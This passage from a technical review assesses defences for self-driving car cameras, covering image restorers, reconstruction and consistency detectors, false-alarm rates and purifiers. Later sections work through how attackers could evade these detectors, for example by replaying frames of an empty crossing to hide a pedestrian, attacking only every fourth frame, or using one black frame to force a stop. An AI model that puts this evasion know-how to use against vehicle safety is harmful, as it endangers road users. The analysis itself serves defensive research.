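$$3 \times 3 \times 64 + 64 \times 128 = 576 + 8{,}192 = 8{,}768.$$

This is about 12% of the original number, but the layer can no longer apply a different spatial filter to each pair of input and output channels. Papachristodoulou and colleagues call DriveGuard lightweight but report neither its total number of weights nor its running time.

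### Measuring a repair

The simplest measure of a repaired image is the mean squared error (MSE). For a clean image $I$ and a repaired image $K$ with $m \times n$ pixels,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\big(I(i,j) - K(i,j)\big)^2.$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error in decibels, relative to the highest possible pixel value $\text{MAX}$:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

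Higher values are better, and halving the MSE adds about three decibels.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_I\mu_K + c_1)(2\sigma_{IK} + c_2)}{(\mu_I^2 + \mu_K^2 + c_1)(\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_K^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, and $\sigma_{IK}$ the covariance, which is high when both images become lighter and darker in the same places. Identical windows score 1. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable in dark or uniform windows.

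The choice of measure matters because restorations with the same MSE and PSNR can differ widely in SSIM. For example, a patch of road has a mean brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and faint markings with a standard deviation of 0.05. One restorer makes the whole patch 0.05 too bright, and another smooths it into uniform grey, erasing the markings. Both results have an MSE of 0.0025 and a PSNR of 26 decibels. With the usual constants, the SSIM is above 0.99 for the brighter patch but only 0.26 for the grey one. A segmentation model would probably still work on the brighter patch but fail on the grey one.

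The researchers trained the network on both measures at once, with a weight of 1 for the squared error and 0.1 for structure:

$$L = 1 \times \text{MSE} + 0.1 \times (1 - \text{SSIM})$$

At the average test scores of the spatio-temporal version, the SSIM term of the loss is 0.0165 and the MSE term is 0.0016, so structure contributes about ten times as much as MSE despite its small weight.

### The images and the damage

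Cityscapes supplied 3,900 real images for training and 880 for testing. The CARLA simulator supplied 1,800 images for training, 450 for validation and 490 for testing, with different towns for training and testing. About 80% of the simulated images had changing weather, including rain, sunset and night. The clean target images included this weather, so the network had to preserve it.

The program added random changes in brightness (Gaussian noise), noise proportional to brightness (speckle), noise that imitates the random arrival of light (Poisson), and salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces scattered pixels with very dark or bright ones. It also drew lines and blank regions in random places. It left one training image in four clean, because the network must not alter unattacked images.

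| Noise level | Pixels replaced by salt-and-pepper noise | Noise variance | Lines and blank regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1–13 |
| 2 | 20% | 4 | 13–25 |
| 3 | 30% | 9 | 25–37 |
| 4 | 40% | 16 | 37–49 |

The paper gives no unit for the variance. If the variance is on the usual 0-to-255 scale, a value of 16 means a typical change of only four brightness steps, so most of the visible damage would come from the other two columns.

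Two classical filters served as comparisons. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar brightness. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood, which makes it a strong baseline for salt-and-pepper noise. If 40% of pixels are bad, half of them white and half black, the median of a 3×3 window is bad only about 4% of the time, because at least five of the nine pixels must be white or at least five must be black. The median filter cannot restore a blank region larger than its window.

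### What the averages show

The segmentation model was DeepLabv3. The table gives averages over the noise levels. The three image scores cover both datasets, but the two segmentation scores cover only CARLA.

| Method | MSE (×1,000) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Pixel accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 27.1 | 25.4 | 0.488 | 0.545 | 0.199 |
| Median filter | 2.28 | 28.2 | 0.748 | 0.528 | 0.248 |
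| Plain autoencoder, MSE loss | 2.38 | 26.9 | 0.742 | 0.529 | 0.202 |
| Skip connections, MSE loss | 1.65 | 28.6 | 0.786 | 0.571 | 0.243 |
| Skip connections, SSIM loss | 1.91 | 28.2 | 0.816 | 0.612 | 0.257 |
| Skip connections, both losses | 1.61 | 28.9 | 0.809 | 0.615 | 0.263 |
| Spatio-temporal, both losses | 1.59 | 29.0 | 0.835 | 0.679 | 0.302 |

The plain autoencoder roughly doubled the segmentation scores on attacked images compared with no protection, but the median filter did as well or better on average. The best single-frame network beat the median filter by only 0.015 in IoU, but by much more in pixel accuracy. Using the previous frame made a clearer difference, raising IoU from 0.263 to 0.302 and pixel accuracy from 0.615 to 0.679.

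A lower pixel error did not reliably mean better segmentation. The network trained on SSIM alone had a 16% higher MSE than the one trained on MSE alone, yet it scored better on both segmentation measures. Adding the previous frame lowered the MSE by only about 1% but raised the IoU by 15%. MSE gives every pixel equal weight, so slightly cleaner sky over a large area can offset a missing lane arrow. Papachristodoulou and colleagues found that SSIM followed segmentation performance more closely than MSE did. The MSE-trained network still preserved clean images better, while the SSIM-trained one did better on strongly damaged images. The combined loss kept most of both advantages.

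The researchers say in the abstract that DriveGuard's performance is within 5–6% of the original model's on clean images. The spatio-temporal version had a pixel accuracy of 74.9% on a clean image, the same as DeepLabv3 without a restorer. Its average of 67.9% is seven percentage points lower, or 9% in relative terms. If that average includes the clean level, the mean over the four damaged levels is about 66%. The researchers report more than 70% for non-extreme attacks and more than 60% for extreme ones. The 5–6% figure therefore fits moderate damage, but the loss could be as much as 15 percentage points at the extreme level.

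The gap in IoU is probably wider. DeepLabv3 had an IoU of 78.6% on clean Cityscapes images. This dropped by about 12.5% on simulated images in good weather and by a further 24% in changing weather, which implies a clean IoU in changing weather of 0.42 if the drops are in percentage points, or 0.52 if they are relative. Either way, the average restored IoU of 0.302 is more than a quarter below clean performance. The estimate is rough, partly because the paper describes the segmentation model's training data inconsistently.

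### What the previous frame contained

The spatio-temporal version could fill in blank regions, and in one example it restored a missing line and arrow on the road. None of the single-frame networks could do this, although they were trained on the same kind of damage. How far the result applies to a real attack depends on the condition of the previous frame, which the paper does not specify.

If blank regions cover 20% of a frame, a clean previous frame can help fill every gap. If the previous frame is also 20% blank but its regions are placed independently, only 4% of the image is missing from both on average, so the previous frame can still help fill four-fifths of the blank area. If the same regions are blank in both frames, the network has nothing to copy from the previous frame. Similarly, averaging two frames halves the noise variance if their noise is independent, but leaves it unchanged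 if the noise is identical.

Papachristodoulou and colleagues applied the damage at random and drew lines and blank regions at random locations. This suggests that they damaged the current and previous frames independently, if they damaged the previous frame at all. Malicious software inside the car could just as easily blank the same region in every frame. DriveGuard reads only one earlier frame, so at 20 frames per second an attacker would have to keep a region blank for only two frames, a tenth of a second, to prevent the earlier frame from providing information about that region.

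The comparison also does not fully establish what caused the improvement, because the second stream gives the network extra weights as well as an extra frame. A version that received the current frame twice would have separated these effects, but the researchers did not report one.

The training and test images also had the same types of damage, so the results give little evidence of how the network would handle glare, blur, a scratched lens cover or other damage it never encountered in training. The researchers did not try optimised perturbations. They tested only one segmentation model, so they did not show whether one restorer can protect many models.

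### Dirt and water that stay in place

Real dirt on a lens is a harder test than random blank regions. According to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), mud and water drops typically stay still or move slowly, and opaque mud can block a camera completely. Restoration helps mainly when dirt only partly blocks the view. Otherwise, a car needs a way to clean the lens, and its software needs to detect the dirt and treat the affected area as uncertain.

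Earlier frames can still help with stationary dirt, because the scene moves behind it. *Let's See Clearly* (2021) used this effect for moving cameras. The method finds dirt by the unusual motion patterns it causes between frames, then fills the covered area with clean pixels from other frames.

In *Video Waterdrop Removal via Spatio-Temporal Fusion in Driving Scenes*, Wen, Wu and Chen (2023) created training data in which synthetic drops persist across frames, as real drops do. They drew 150 to 400 drops on the first frame of each five-frame sequence, moved each drop by one pixel per frame, and gradually blurred it to imitate evaporation. Their network estimates how much usable information remains at each pixel, strengthens the background where a drop is partly transparent, and suppresses areas that a drop hides completely. It then fills these areas using the rest of the image and the other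 frames. Removing the step that combines frames lowered the PSNR on synthetic test videos from 29.6 to 28.0 decibels.

Earlier frames help most towards the edges of the image and least straight ahead, where a hidden obstacle matters most. With the camera from the earlier example, a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and half a metre to one side of the direction of travel moves outwards in the image by little more than one pixel over five frames. A drop 50 pixels wide could therefore hide a small or distant figure in all five. The post at the roadside moves 12 pixels between two frames and soon emerges from behind the same drop.

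Wen and colleagues also found that a model could score better on synthetic images but do worse on real ones. Training on synthetic videos alone gave a PSNR of 30.1 decibels on the synthetic test set, compared with 29.6 when the training also included real photographs. On real driving scenes, however, the mixed training produced more natural colours and removed more small drops. They had no clean versions of the real videos, so they asked 30 people to choose the best-looking result, and about 78% of the choices favoured their method. They did not measure whether the restoration improved a perception model's performance.

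### Weather that changes gradually

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One Video Restoration under Smoothly Evolving Unknown Weather Degradations*, criticised an earlier video benchmark for damaging each frame independently, which broke the natural continuity of the damage. They created videos in which rain, snow and haze grow, fade and overlap gradually, and trained a network named ORCANet to remove these effects.

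Li and colleagues also measured how much each part of the network contributed. On the MOT17 video collection, with several kinds of weather changing at once, a single-frame network reached a PSNR of 26.7 decibels. Adding neighbouring frames, aligned by estimated motion, raised this to 27.0. The full network, which also estimates the amount of haze and the type of weather, reached 30.0. On the DAVIS video collection, the three values were 25.1, 26.0 and 27.1. Neighbouring frames alone helped only modestly when they contained similar damage. These figures do not show how much neighbouring frames would help a perception model, since adding the previous frame in DriveGuard raised the PSNR by little more than 0.1 decibels but improved segmentation considerably. Li and colleagues ran no perception model on their restored videos.

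ORCANet is also unsuitable for a moving car in its present form. It passes information backwards as well as forwards through a video, so it needs future frames. It processes long videos in clips of 80 frames, which last four seconds at 20 frames per second. The synthetic videos assume slow camera movement. The researchers judged the results on real rain and haze by eye.

### Damage absent from training

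An image restoration network used on the road will encounter damage that its developers did not anticipate. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025) addresses this problem for dirt, raindrops, muddy water and particles on glass by adapting the network during use. The method needs only one image, which makes it easy to apply, but it cannot use earlier frames to recover what thick mud hides.

Large competitions do not necessarily test whether a method can handle kinds of damage it was not trained on. *NTIRE 2026 The Second Challenge on Day and Night Raindrop Removal* (2026) describes a competition with 168 registered teams, 17 of which submitted valid final entries. Its real-world dataset has 14,139 training images and 593 test images, taken under different lighting and focus conditions. The teams trained and tested on raindrops from the same collection, so good results at removing raindrops do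 not show that a method can handle other damage.

*UDA-Restoration* (Bibi and Kamal, 2026) draws stronger conclusions than its evidence supports. Bibi and Kamal trained a single-frame restorer for driving images on a mixture of synthetic and real damage, and reported that it generalised to unseen snow and sensor distortion. They supported this with example pictures instead of scores, and they list both snow and sensor distortion among the synthetic damage used in training. They also concluded that restoration improves segmentation. The mIoU of U-Net, a segmentation model, fell from 0.649 on clean images to 0.497 on blurred ones and 0.526 in fog, but they give no score for the same images after restoration. The restorer's PSNR and SSIM match those of its best supervised rival to the last reported digit, which the paper does not explain.

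Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, carried out a much stronger test. Their method repairs the internal features of a perception model instead of the image. The models in question combine several cameras into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid that represents the surroundings from above. RESBev takes the grid from the previous time step, uses the car's own movement to predict the current grid, and then adds information from the damaged current images:

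$$f_t^{\text{restored}} = f_t^{\text{predicted}} + \alpha \cdot A\big(f_t^{\text{predicted}}, f_t^{\text{damaged}}\big)$$

$A$ selects current features that fit the prediction, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of them to add.

In a preliminary comparison under noise, repairing the BEV grid gave an IoU of 0.316, compared with 0.164 for repairing the features of the separate camera images. Results also depended on how past frames were used. A single-frame model scored 0.155, two methods that merged past and current features scored 0.202 and 0.223, and prediction from past frames scored 0.301. According to Zhuo and colleagues, merging lets damage from the current frame into the result. DriveGuard merges the features of two frames, so it may share this weakness, though they did not test it.

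The training procedure is also clearer than DriveGuard's. The current images were always damaged, while the past images were clean or damaged at random. Training used fog, excessive brightness, lost frames and two kinds of optimised perturbation. The researchers then tested five kinds of damage excluded from training: snow, dead cameras, noise, darkness and another optimised perturbation. The table shows the average IoU for vehicles over the first four, on nuScenes driving recordings.

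| Perception model | Clean images | Unseen damage, no repair | Unseen damage, with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 0.330 | 0.093 | 0.283 |
| SimpleBEV | 0.557 | 0.172 | 0.337 |
| GaussianLSS | 0.428 | 0.160 | 0.318 |
| BEVFormer | 0.467 | 0.263 | 0.394 |

All four models improved substantially, although SimpleBEV regained only about three-fifths of its clean score. This is progress beyond DriveGuard, which was tested only on the kinds of damage it was trained on. But most of the new kinds closely resembled damage in the training set. Darkness and excessive brightness both rescale pixel values, snow and fog both reduce contrast, and a dead camera resembles a lost frame. The test shows that the method can handle damage similar to what it was trained on, which is easier than handling a scratched lens or a film that shifts the view.

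The repaired scores barely changed with the severity of the damage. When one, two and four of the six cameras were dark, SimpleBEV scored 0.239, 0.169 and 0.112 without repair. With repair, it scored 0.337 or 0.338 in each case. This suggests that most of the result came from the prediction. Another experiment supports this. On the kinds of damage used in training, LSS reached an average IoU of 0.267 with the prediction alone, and only 0.290 when the current images were added.

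Relying heavily on prediction is risky when something new enters the scene. The researchers acknowledge that the predictor cannot anticipate a car that suddenly drives into view, so information about it must come from the current images. But the selection step favours features that fit the prediction, so it could suppress an unexpected car along with the damage. An average over all vehicles hides this problem because most vehicles in a frame were already there a moment earlier. The paper does not report a separate score for newly arrived vehicles, which would show how serious the problem is.

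### Damage that lasts

*RCT-AD* (2026) describes how memory can also spread damage, with unreliable features stored from one moment affecting later perception, prediction and planning. Zhuo and colleagues tested this by damaging 50 time steps in a row and reusing each repaired grid to predict the next. With LSS, the IoU under each kind of damage fell by at most about 2% relative to the first step. For dead cameras, it fell from 0.283 to 0.278.

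This disturbance lasts far longer than DriveGuard's two-frame design could compensate for, but it raises the same question about independent damage. The program chose the dead cameras at random, and the paper does not specify whether the same ones stayed dark for all 50 steps. If the choice changed each time, a camera that was dark at one step could supply information at the next. A camera covered with opaque tape stays dark, so the prediction for its part of the scene eventually has no recent observation to use.

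The other cameras can fill part of such a gap. *M²-Occ* (2026) rebuilds missing views from neighbouring cameras for a model that predicts which parts of the surrounding 3D space are occupied, and by what. According to the paper, such models have had little testing with failed cameras. Neighbouring cameras usually overlap only near the edges of their images, so the centre of a missing view must still be largely inferred.

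A network must also repair images in time for the car to act on them. The waterdrop network of Wen and colleagues took half a second to process a frame of 960×512 pixels, and a car at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time. RESBev slowed BEVFormer only from 2.7 to 2.4 sets of images per second, but even the unprotected model was much too slow for a camera running at 20 frames per second. *LaverNet* (2025), a smaller network that removes several kinds of damage from video, has about 362,000 weights, while two earlier networks each have more than 40 million.

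## Tests of reconstruction and consistency as an alarm

An autoencoder can be trained to restore damaged images or to detect attacks. Papachristodoulou and colleagues trained DriveGuard to rebuild clean images from damaged ones. A restorer of this kind processes every frame the same way and does not indicate whether anyone has tampered with it. An autoencoder used as a detector leaves the image unchanged and raises an alarm when its reconstruction error is large. Developers usually train it only on normal driving, so it should rebuild attacked frames badly.

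### The score and the threshold

The usual score $s_t$ for the frame at time $t$ is the mean squared error between the frame and its reconstruction, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The detector raises an alarm when $s_t > \theta$, where $\theta$ is a threshold the developer sets. Some detectors instead predict the current frame from earlier ones and compare the prediction with the actual frame. In both designs, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

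A network that rebuilds every image well cannot detect unusual ones by their reconstruction error. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes a network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. Among about 10,000 test images, a picture of a shoe had the largest error, 0.062. If the network had learned to copy its input exactly, it would have rebuilt the shoe perfectly. Developers prevent copying by making the network rebuild each image from a short description. If the description is too short, however, the network also rebuilds unusual but harmless scenes badly, which causes false alarms.

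Even a short description does not guarantee that anomalies stand out. Suppose the training data are pairs of numbers such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), and a simple autoencoder learns to describe each pair by its position along the line through them. It turns (1, 2) into (1.5, 1.5), a visible error, but it rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly, although nothing like it occurred in training. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) reports failures with several network designs, on tables of numbers and real images, even when the description was short enough in principle.

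### Detectors for false frames

Early work on car cameras dealt with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework that many research vehicles use to pass data between programs. ROS did not protect these messages, so an attacker on the same network could read, replace or add camera frames. *Real-time attack detection on robot cameras* (Lagraa, Cailac and colleagues, 2019) compared each frame with the previous one using six similarity measures. A statistical method for rare events set the alarm threshold from the values seen so far.

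The tests covered ten attacks on a ten-minute driving video with more than 15,000 frames. Almost all the measures detected black frames, white frames, a strongly blurred frame, a frame from the past and a run of repeated frames. They missed slight blur, a black rectangle over a car, another over a traffic light, and a red light recoloured green. The missed changes were small in area, but three of the four concealed or altered something a driver must see.

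*Intrusion detection on robot cameras using spatio-temporal autoencoders* (Amrouche, Lagraa and colleagues, 2020) replaced the comparison of neighbouring frames with a learned comparison. Its autoencoder reconstructs the camera's images from the sequence of frames, and identifies suspicious frames by the difference between the input and the reconstruction. It needs no examples of attacks for training. The paper reported better results than earlier methods in several scenarios on recordings from self-driving car cameras.

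The attacks in these two studies inspired those in *EVENT* (Aivatoglou, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2023). EVENT predicts the next frame from the previous five with a convolutional LSTM, a network that carries a memory from frame to frame and updates it with convolutions. It compares the prediction with the actual frame using mean squared error and structural similarity. The researchers trained it on footage from a rear-facing car camera and tested it on three recordings. They inserted black, white and random-colour frames into these recordings, as well as frames from 150 frames earlier. EVENT detected every black, white and random-colour frame.

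| Recording | Frames per second | Normal frames wrongly flagged | Replayed frames detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-facing car camera | 2 | 71 of 1,350 (5.3%) | 16 of 19 |
| Front-facing car camera | 6 | 221 of 1,800 (12.3%) | 16 of 16 |
| Downward-facing tram camera | 10 | 124 of 265 (46.8%) | 13 of 13 |

The false alarms are too frequent for use on the road. On the tram recording, only 72 of the 196 alarms were correct. Aivatoglou and colleagues report this result as an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 77%. But that score is an average over five classes, and three of them are the easily detected black, white and random-colour frames. It also counts every false alarm against the replayed frames alone. The same counts give about 62% with only two classes, normal and abnormal.

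The researchers set the thresholds using the first 10% of each recording, which they suggested may not have represented the roads, tunnels and landscape in the rest of the trip. A car maker would face the same problem on a larger scale, because a threshold set in one place must work in many others.

EVENT also shrinks each frame to 64×64 pixels before processing it. If the rear-facing camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 30 metres away is about 57 pixels tall in the original image and two to four pixels tall after shrinking. Removing that pedestrian would hardly change the score. Processing took about 43 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for the test recordings but not for a camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds.

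### Reconstruction error on a steering model

In *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Hussain and Hong (2023) protected DAVE-2, an NVIDIA model that converts a camera image directly into a steering angle. They trained an autoencoder on normal images and tested the threshold rule above against four kinds of noise and three kinds of optimised attack. With a threshold of 0.05, the method detected 82% to 93.5% of attacked frames, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 9% to 14.6% of normal ones.

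Detection depended heavily on the strength of the noise. At the lowest of five levels, the autoencoder caught 54.5% of frames with Gaussian noise and 67.5% of those with impulse noise. From the third level upwards, it caught all the noisy frames. Hussain and Hong concluded that autoencoders can detect any type of perturbation attack, which is hard to reconcile with missing almost half the frames with weak Gaussian noise. Their "false detection rate" measures how often the detector accepted attacked frames as normal, so a value of zero does not mean that there were no false alarms.

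Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was only 21% to 37%. It depends on how common attacks are. If $\pi$ is the share of frames that someone has attacked, $T$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $F$ the share of normal frames that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The reported values imply that roughly 3% to 10% of the test frames were attacked. If one frame in 10,000 were attacked, with $T$ = 93% and $F$ = 9%, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

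### Agreement between cameras and successive frames

A detector can also look for contradictions between several views of the same scene. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses three forward cameras with overlapping views and two successive frames from each. A small convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer block, which weighs the items in a set against one another, compares the three cameras, and another compares the two points in time. The detector then labels the input as normal or as one of three attacks.

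Those attacks were blur that imitates the effect of sound on an image stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and small pixel changes that make an object detector report objects that are not there. Sahu and colleagues first measured how the attacks affected two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. Both systems combine cameras with LiDAR, and the attacks left the LiDAR data intact.

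The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. A collision with another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.6, so a car that finishes the route after two such collisions scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The table shows the scores under blur.

| System | No attack | Every 11th frame | Every 4th frame | Every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
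| Transfuser | 100 | 36 | 18 | 0.13 |
| Interfuser | 74.2 | 70 | 26.1 | 1.5 |

When every frame was blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. When only every 11th frame was blurred, which is fewer than two frames a second at 20 frames per second, it still had two collisions.

The other attacks gave less regular results. Transfuser scored 23.4 when weak ghost objects appeared in every frame but only 1.1 when they appeared in every fourth. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under interference than without any attack. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on whether a disturbance falls on something important. The scores also appear to come from single runs, and CARLA results vary between runs, so differences between individual settings mean little. The collapse under continuous blur is much too large for this variation to explain.

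The AD² detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. A simple sharpness measure found every blurred frame, but it found none of the frames with ghost objects and only 12% of those with interference. CyberDet, a larger neural network, reached 98.1% overall. AD² has 1.1 million weights, compared with CyberDet's 23.5 million, and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card.

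This perfect score came from favourable conditions. The training set contained the same three attacks, so the test does not show whether AD² would detect a fourth. The test images came from a route not used in training, but only from that one route. The 1,780 normal samples are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in $N$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true false-alarm rate is about $3/N$, which is 0.17% here. Samples from one route are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

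### Agreement between detection and segmentation

Two perception models that process the same image can also be used to check each other. GuardAI, an EU research project on the security of AI in vehicles and drones, described such a check in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026). For each box from the object detector, the software finds the most common segmentation label inside the box. If the detector labels the object a car and most of the pixels in the box are also labelled "car", the box passes. The image's score depends on how many boxes pass.

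Pikoulis and colleagues found that attacks often lowered this score clearly even when detection accuracy stayed fairly high, but they reported no detection or false-alarm rates. Because the check starts from the detector's boxes, it can also fail when an attack makes the detector miss a pedestrian. The pedestrian then has no box to check, and the remaining boxes may all agree.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this by counting unmatched objects on both sides. Their segmentation models outline each object separately. A pair matches if the two models give the same label and their regions overlap enough, for instance with an IoU above 0.5. With $M$ matching pairs, $N_{\text{det}}$ detected objects and $N_{\text{seg}}$ segmented ones, the consistency score is

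$$C = \frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}} + C_{\text{seg}}}, \qquad C_{\text{det}} = \frac{M}{N_{\text{det}}}, \quad C_{\text{seg}} = \frac{M}{N_{\text{seg}}}.$$

If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight, and six pairs match, the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.75, and the score is 0.67. A score below a threshold triggers an alarm.

The tests covered 30 pairs of models and 1,000 street images, with PGD attacks that changed pixels by up to 16 brightness steps out of 255. The measure of performance was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The AUC exceeded 85% for every pair and 95% for most, and the best pair reached 99.9%.

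The check can work even when an attack fools both models. A perturbation computed against one detector cut the mAP of a segmentation model with the same backbone from 0.198 to 0.015, but the two models made different mistakes, so their outputs still disagreed. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend choosing pairs of models by how differently they fail, even if both may be weak.

These attacks disrupted the whole image, often by creating many false objects. Hiding a single pedestrian would lower the score much less. If both models normally find the same 20 objects and the detector now misses one, $C_{\text{det}}$ is 1, $C_{\text{seg}}$ is 0.95 and the score is 0.97. Chen and colleagues note that a threshold as high as 0.75 causes false alarms, and the score under this attack would stay far above that.

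### False alarms in an hour of driving

A camera that delivers 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of normal frames raises 108 false alarms an hour. The perfect AD² result is compatible with a higher number, about 180 an hour at this frame rate. A detector with an AUC of 99.9% could also need at least 108 false alarms an hour to catch any attack. This would happen if 0.1% of clean images scored as more suspicious than every attacked image and the rest scored as less suspicious.

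One remedy is to raise the alarm only after three flagged frames in a row. If errors in neighbouring frames were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging three given frames would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and a false alarm would occur about once in 9,300 hours.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, though, so whatever causes an error in one is likely to cause it in the next. A tunnel, low sun or an unusual lorry can stay in view for seconds. Suppose that after each wrongly flagged frame, the next is also wrong with probability $c$. If a share $p$ of normal frames is wrong overall, the number of false alarms per hour that last at least three frames is

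$$108{,}000 \times p\,(1-c)\,c^2.$$

The factor $p(1-c)$ is the chance that a new run of errors begins at a given frame, and $c^2$ is the chance that it continues for two more frames. With $p$ = 0.1%, this gives the following results.

| Chance that the next frame is also wrong | Flagged frames per hour | Separate runs per hour | Runs of three or more per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 108 | 108 | 0.0001 |
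| 50% | 108 | 54 | 13.5 |
| 90% | 108 | 10.8 | 8.7 |

At 90%, the rule removes only about a fifth of the separate alarms. The true value of $c$ depends on the detector and the road, and developers can measure it only on long, continuous recordings. AD² used pairs of frames taken a second apart, which makes its test scenes more varied but does not show how long a false alarm would last.

An attacker can also evade the rule by attacking only some frames. Blurring every fourth frame cut Transfuser's driving score to 18, but it would not trigger the rule even if the detector labelled every frame correctly, because there are never three attacked frames in a row. Requiring any three of the last twelve frames to be flagged would catch this attack, but would also cause more false alarms.

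### Attacks that leave little to detect

Small perturbations barely change the reconstruction error. Suppose the attacker changes no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, the reconstruction stays the same, and the change is uncorrelated with the existing error. Then the reconstruction error rises by at most $\varepsilon^2$. In the benchmark described earlier, changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 made almost every segmentation model fail, but under these assumptions they add at most $(8/255)^2 \approx 0.001$ to the error. Hussain and Hong's threshold was 50 times higher than this increase. DriveGuard's average error, 0.0016, was also higher, even though its developers had trained it to rebuild images accurately.

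A gradual attack can escape detectors that compare neighbouring frames. If an image loses 0.5% of its brightness per frame, it is 78% darker after ten seconds at 30 frames a second. Between frames, a pixel of medium brightness changes by only 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, which adds about 0.000006 to the squared difference. A detector that examines single frames might notice the final dark image, unless its training data included night driving. The threshold method that Lagraa and colleagues used can follow slow drift, which helps at dusk but could also make it adapt to a slow attack.

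Replayed video presents a similar difficulty. Aivatoglou and colleagues found that recent frames were harder to detect than old ones when replayed, especially when the vehicle was standing still. An attacker could therefore hide a pedestrian stepping out in front of a waiting car by repeating a picture of the empty crossing. A long replay is also harder to detect than the isolated frames in the EVENT test, because after five false frames the network predicts the next one entirely from false images, and a smooth recording will match its predictions.

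Other patterns are consistent over time because they are real objects. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed pattern for the body of a car. As another vehicle approaches and its viewing angle changes, the pattern makes that vehicle's perception software place the patterned car slightly further to one side in each frame. The software interprets this as the car cutting in. In tests on nuScenes recordings, with the pattern added digitally, the attack caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases.

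Each frame in this attack follows smoothly from the previous one, and overlapping cameras would all record the same pattern. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on camera-based target tracking, deliberately makes the pattern on an umbrella consistent across space and time to bypass defences that check for such consistency.

### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe halt or hand control to a backup system with precomputed actions, such as parking. They left this for future work and did not connect AD² to either driving system, so their driving scores measure the damage from the attacks but not how much of it the detector could prevent.

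Stopping after an alarm can be dangerous. From 100 km/h, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes nearly 14 seconds and 190 metres. During that time the car must still stay in its lane and avoid other vehicles, using cameras that the detector has just flagged as unreliable. Harder braking shortens the distance but increases the risk of a collision from behind, and Ju and colleagues count unnecessary hard braking among the goals of an attack. Stopping at every alarm also makes attacks easier. A thief who wants to stop a lorry would not need a convincing false stop sign, because one black frame would be enough to set off a detector like EVENT.

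A milder response, such as slowing down and leaving more space, reduces the harm from a false alarm but doesn't eliminate it. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses under attack to its safety controller. Without any attack, the controller's caution made Interfuser drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, and it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

A planner can respond more selectively if the alarm identifies what is wrong. AD² identifies the type of attack but not the affected camera or object. GuardAI checks each box separately, so a planner could treat one doubtful object as a possible obstacle and continue to use the rest of the image. For safety, the planner would have to keep that object in its plan until better evidence arrived, so an attacker could still slow the car with a false obstacle.

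## Tests with optimised perturbations

Purifiers try to remove optimised perturbations from an image before it reaches the perception model. On road images, they have recovered much of the accuracy lost to attacks optimised against the model alone. Few researchers have attacked the purifier and model together on a driving task. Outside driving, such attacks have often removed most of the purifier's benefit.

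### From denoising autoencoders to purifiers

An early purifier, *MagNet* (2017), used denoising autoencoders in two ways. A detector rejected images with a large reconstruction error, and a "reformer" replaced the remaining images with their reconstructions. On handwritten digits, MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images only from 99.4% to 99.1%, and accuracy stayed above 99% under every attack but one. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, accuracy stayed above 75% under all the attacks. MagNet was not trained on any of these attacks, but the attackers did not know about the defence.

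Within months, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated MagNet with only slightly larger perturbations, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed that an attacker did not need to know MagNet was there. About 70% of the images from an existing attack, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, got past the default version on CIFAR-10.

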